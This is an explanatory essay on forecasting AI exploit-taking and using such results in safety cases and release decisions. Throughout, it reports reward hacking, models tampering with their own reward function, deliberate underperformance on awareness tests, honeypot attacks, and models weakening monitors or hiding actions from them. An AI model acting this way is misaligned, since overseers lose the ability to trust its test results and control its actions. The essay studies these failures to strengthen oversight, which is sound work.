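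A nearly clean test can precede frequent cheating, as in *Countdown-Code*. In the main runs, no pattern took hold with an exposure below 1.92 rewards per step. If a grader always accepted an exploit, a rate of 0.75 percent, the upper bound after 400 clean runs, would give an exposure of 0.0075 × 256, which also happens to be 1.92. In this set-up, 400 clean runs would therefore barely have ruled out an exploit that training could amplify. The threshold will differ for other models and training methods.

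Exploitation occurred only on problems that the model had rarely solved before training. On those problems, an accepted exploit was often one of the few answers to earn a reward, so it had a much larger effect on training. This fits Gabor and colleagues' concern about harder tasks. In the two runs where the researchers blocked the winning pattern, the model began exploiting another pattern only 10 or 20 steps later than before.

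But the method covers only exploits that somebody has listed and that the starting model already tries. An exploit beyond the current model's ability has an exposure of zero, so the method would predict that the successor never learns it. Even among known patterns, exposure predicted only which would come first, and in several runs another pattern later took over. The evidence comes from one model with 1.5 billion parameters, which never exploited the judge within 300 steps when no patterns were planted. Lyu and colleagues forecast changes within a single training run, whereas successive generations may differ in size, data and much else.

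### What a sound forecast would need

A sound forecast should specify the test, the predicted exploit rate and a range before anyone runs the successor. Testers should then rerun the older models alongside the successor, giving them all the same tools and access. They should report each kind of exploit separately, log failed attempts, and add tasks that are as hard for the new model as the original tasks were for the old one. They should also keep some exploits unpublished and out of training.

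The forecaster also needs to know how the successor's training will differ. More reinforcement learning on tasks with weak graders is a reason to predict a higher exploit rate, and penalties for unauthorised actions a lower one. Outsiders usually lack this information, so the developer can best make the forecast, and others will want it in writing before the results come in.

Finally, the forecast should include a chance that the next model brings a new kind of exploit, because extending the trend in known exploits implicitly sets that chance to zero. Williams and colleagues know of one significant new kind of misbehaviour in ChatGPT across four releases of GPT-5-series models, or one in three steps from one model to the next. A forecaster who knew nothing else would give the next step a (1 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 40 percent, chance of bringing another, by the same reasoning that Littlewood and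 Strigini applied to a developer's record of successful products. Three steps are very little evidence, and a larger jump in ability should probably raise the figure.

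## How should such results count in decisions to train or release a stronger model?

When deciding whether to train or release a stronger model, a developer has to consider the model's forecast exploit rate, how much harm an exploit could do, and what would stop it. Engineers in industries such as aviation and nuclear power set out this kind of reasoning in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the most advanced AI models use safety cases to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, as well as to deploy. A developer might therefore need a safety case before a training run, when there is no new model to test.

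### Where a decline fits in a safety case

A developer can argue that a model couldn't do the harm even if it tried (an inability argument) or that it could but won't (a propensity argument). Suppose the hypothetical coding agent's grading script runs on another machine. The developer could support an inability argument by telling the agent to break into that machine and recording that it fails. A propensity argument would require giving the agent a way in and recording that it leaves the machine alone.

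By definition, a decline can support only the propensity argument, that the agent is unwilling to use exploits. An unprompted attempt that fails is some evidence of inability, but it counts against the propensity argument because the agent was willing to try. If a developer reports only that no exploit succeeded, readers can't tell whether the agent declined or failed, so they don't know which argument the runs support.

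An argument that a model is safe because it can't use exploits stops holding as developers build more capable successors. An argument that it is disinclined to use them can still hold after a gain in skill if the model has learned to avoid unintended routes regardless of their chance of success. But further training can undermine this second argument without adding any skill, as happened when reinforcement learning rewarded Khalifa and colleagues' fine-tuned models for cheating.

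### DeepMind's inability case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025 Google DeepMind published an inability case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerned scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. The argument had two steps:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and how people are using it.
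2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities, because it did badly on tests of them.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, from April 2026, disputes both steps. Barrett and colleagues counter the first with an example of severe harm that involved no stealth. In 2012, a faulty software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. A model with similar access might do as much damage without hiding anything.

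The reviewers object to the second step on the grounds that DeepMind had fewer independent tests than it seemed. Nine of the eleven situational-awareness tests required the same insight, that the model had to change a configuration file to finish its task, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. If each independent result doubled the odds that the model lacked awareness, eleven would multiply those odds by 2,048 and three by 8. The reviewers thought only two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support. In another of the five, models swayed people's decisions 35 to 56 percent of the time without being detected.

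The argument was also partly circular. A model aware enough to underperform on purpose could also fail the awareness tests on purpose, so treating its failure as inability assumes part of what DeepMind wanted to establish. The reviewers describe another circularity that affects successors. Google uses Gemini models to write and review code, including code for safety systems, so a misaligned model could weaken a monitor or loosen the scoring of a test, and its successor would then face the weaker version. The reviewers rated the plausibility of this as low to moderate, but rising.

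DeepMind expected its case to hold for immediate successors within four months. The reviewers replied that no measurable condition marked the end of that period, and that DeepMind would use the time to improve the abilities the model was supposed to lack. Planning and an understanding of other minds make a model more useful but also help it deceive people, and a sufficiently stealthy model would hide its stealth from the tests meant to measure it.

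The reviewers concluded that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't show these abilities reliably on DeepMind's tasks, and only weakly supported the claim that it lacked them in deployment. DeepMind clarified its main claim beforehand and had a chance to comment on a draft, but the review reports no reply to the objections. Barrett and colleagues couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to approve a release or meant it as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for a release. They also praised the case as unusually explicit for a public safety argument, which is partly why they could find so many faults.

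### Grading a negative result

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) offers a way to grade such evidence. It covers 19 studies of properties that could make AI systems hard to control, such as deception and reward hacking. Three raters scored each study on three kinds of validity, using the criteria condensed in the table.

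| Validity | Reasonable | Proceed with caution | Insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construct: does the test measure what it should? | Precise definition; testers addressed other explanations | Some other explanations remain open | Vague definition, or testers ignored obvious explanations |
| Content: does it cover the whole property? | Several aspects | The core, but few set-ups | A narrow slice |
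| External: do the findings carry over to real use? | Varied models and prompts, realistic conditions, a check for test recognition | Somewhat artificial conditions, no check for test recognition | One model or scenario, or results that probably come from the test itself |

The finding is speculative if any score is "insufficient". Otherwise, it is strong evidence if at least two scores are "reasonable", and weak evidence if fewer than two are.

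GPT-6 Astra never attacked the honeypot, and the grades this result gets depend on the claim it is used to support. One such claim is that Astra rarely attacks nearby services during hard hacking tasks. OpenAI addressed some rival explanations, since Astra had the skill to attack and longer time budgets made no difference. But OpenAI didn't publish how often Astra noticed the flaw, and Astra may have silently recognised the test. The test also used only two planted services in an artificial setting. All three scores for this claim should probably be "proceed with caution", which makes the absence of attacks weak evidence for it.

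Two services are too few to support the claim that Astra rarely uses exploits of any kind, so the content score falls to "insufficient" and the finding becomes speculative. A claim about Astra's successor also fails on external validity, because none of the runs involved the successor. A speculative finding can still make a claim slightly more or less likely. Uuk and colleagues warn that their label hides the direction of the evidence.

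None of the 19 studies scored "reasonable" for external validity. Only one, from DeepMind, received the strong grade. Barrett and colleagues found its awareness tests narrow and counted nine near-duplicates, which makes it hard to accept the view of two of Uuk and colleagues' three raters that the tests covered situational awareness reasonably well. The grading rule also lets good construct and content scores outweigh doubts about real use, which is too lenient for a release decision. The scheme is more useful for finding the weaknesses in a negative result than for grading it overall.

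### Would the test catch a model that does cheat?

A laboratory that tests blood for a virus also tests a sample known to contain the virus, called a positive control. If the control tests negative, something is wrong with the test. For an offered-exploit test, the control is a model that testers know is prone to using exploits, often because they trained it to be. If that model also declines the exploit, the test probably can't distinguish prone models from averse ones, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

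GPT-5.6 Sol serves as a control of this kind for OpenAI's honeypot, although OpenAI didn't train it for that purpose. Sol attacked the honeypot in more than half of its runs, so the test can detect a model like Sol. This is good evidence against the complaint that the set-up was too contrived to tempt any model.

Using Sol as a control doesn't answer the objection that Astra recognised the test. Sol mentioned being evaluated less often than Astra on OpenAI's internal coding tasks, and a control that doesn't recognise the honeypot can't show what an exploit-prone model would do if it recognised it. A model trained to use exploits except when it suspects a test would be a better control. Hua and colleagues have already trained a model to behave differently when it recognises an evaluation. If a version trained to cheat left the honeypot alone, Astra's not using the exploit would be no evidence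 that it doesn't cheat when it suspects no test.

An experiment that Uuk and colleagues review shows how easily a test can miss exploits, even in a model trained to game its rewards. Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models on a series of tasks that became increasingly easy to game. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward function in new environments without being trained to, and later training against such behaviour didn't eliminate it. But the models rewrote the function in less than 1 percent of runs. If the rate were 0.5 percent, a test of 100 runs would find no cases 61 percent of the time.

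The low rate could also mean that the training had produced only a weak tendency to tamper with rewards. A clean control is therefore ambiguous unless the same model cheats often elsewhere. Testers need to update the control for each generation, because a honeypot that fooled Sol may be obvious to a more capable model that is equally prone to cheating.

The detector also needs a control. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that appeared when staff began using a model trained for long tasks. After building a new monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of the environments in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. This result shows how well the monitor catches known failures but gives little evidence about new ones.

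### What developers require before training and release

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bases the required safeguards on a model's capability. A model that reaches the "High" level in a dangerous area needs safeguards before deployment. One that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Under these rules, a capable model needs safeguards even if it has a record of declining to use exploits.

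Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has also asked for more evidence about propensity. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company has introduced safety cases and requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before external release. During training, when OpenAI is less certain of a model's alignment, it relies more on isolation and monitoring.

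Before training, the successor doesn't exist, so its predecessor's refusals to use exploits are among the few pieces of behavioural evidence available. That evidence is weak, so the developer should plan the run as if the new model might take exploits. During training, testers can examine intermediate versions. By release, they can test the finished model, and its own results should largely replace its predecessor's.

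A developer can also get more direct evidence about the successor by training at a smaller scale before committing to a large run. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August 2026 while it did smaller-scale training and evaluations to gather more evidence of alignment. If the small run uses the same tasks and graders as the large one, it can reveal exploits that the training rewards, but not strategies that only the larger model could use.

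A model that passes the tests required before internal use may still behave badly once in use. OpenAI's existing tests missed the long-running model's failures, and the company paused access when those failures appeared. OpenAI concluded that a test should match the tasks and run lengths of real use. It built new tests from the incidents and found that models that did better on them also behaved more safely in use. This is encouraging evidence that some test results predict behaviour in use, but only for failures that OpenAI had already seen.

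### How long can an old result stand in for a new test?

Developers have used both elapsed time and computing power to decide when to retest models. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, as Barrett and colleagues describe it, uses alert thresholds, test results that trigger a response before a model reaches a dangerous capability level. If a model stays below the threshold, DeepMind assumes that models it develops before the next regular round of tests will also stay below the dangerous level. OpenAI's first framework required dangerous capabilities to be retested at least every time effective training compute doubled, according to *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a forum summary.

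*A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* preferred this to Anthropic's policy at the time, which allowed a larger increase between tests. It noted that in-context learning, the ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt, had emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute, so a dangerous ability might emerge over a threefold increase or less.

These rules suit capabilities better than propensities. A capability score can fall short of a danger level by some margin, and if scores usually rise gradually, that margin provides some protection until the next test. An exploit rate of zero provides no such margin. In *Countdown-Code*, models began cheating frequently within about 100 steps of reinforcement learning, which presumably took a tiny fraction of the compute already spent on them. A rule that called for new tests only after compute had doubled would have missed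 the change.

A better rule for exploits would require a new test whenever the developer changes the training tasks, the graders or the model's access to tools, and at short intervals during reinforcement learning. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework is a step towards this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, it provides for automated tests that can keep pace with frequent model updates, and allows OpenAI to reopen earlier assessments when new data appear.

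If a model declines exploits under harsher conditions than it will meet in use, that might provide some margin of safety. Nobody has established how much further training the model could undergo before losing that margin.

### Would this standard block every release?

Developers can fairly object that no finite number of declines proves a model safe. If regulators demanded proof, nobody could release anything, including models safer than the ones already in use. Barrett and colleagues agree, as the reliability engineers did, that tests alone can't provide the assurance usually expected of systems that could cause severe harm.

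They ask for other kinds of evidence as well, and for rigour in proportion to the possible harm. They want developers to define the system and its permissions, describe the oversight in detail, and say what would make the case no longer valid. Where doubts remain, the developer should estimate the risk and explain why it is acceptable. A negative result then has to support only part of the argument.

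Suppose a developer can accept one undetected exploit per 10,000 opportunities. Without a monitor, the developer would need about 30,000 independent clean runs to establish that the model stays within this limit. If a monitor catches and stops 99 percent of exploits, the model can exploit up to one in 100 opportunities and stay within the limit, so about 300 clean runs are enough. The developer can repeat a test of that size for every new model.

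The calculation holds only if the monitor catches 99 percent of the exploits the model would choose in use, including new ones, and catches them in time. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, and expects staff to pause the activity if they can't dismiss the alert within another 30. Many exploits would be over by then. METR and Redwood Research also found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't verified this. A successor that found such a weakness could make both the monitor and the exploit test look better than they were.

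Uuk and colleagues add that strong evidence may be unattainable for the most dangerous behaviours, because a fully realistic test would itself be dangerous. They recommend responding to weak evidence by looking for more, through independent testing and incident reports, rather than by dismissing the risk. Limited use can supply some of that evidence. OpenAI learned of the long-running model's failures by letting employees use it, which a ban on all use until testing was complete would have prevented. This argument for limited use is weaker where a first failure could do serious damage outside the company.

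Time is a more practical difficulty, because a review could finish about when the case it examines stops applying. Barrett and colleagues' review took six people about one day a week for three months, and DeepMind's case covered successors for only four months. Reviewers could save time by agreeing on the argument, the tests and the controls before training ends, so that only the new results need checking when the model is ready.
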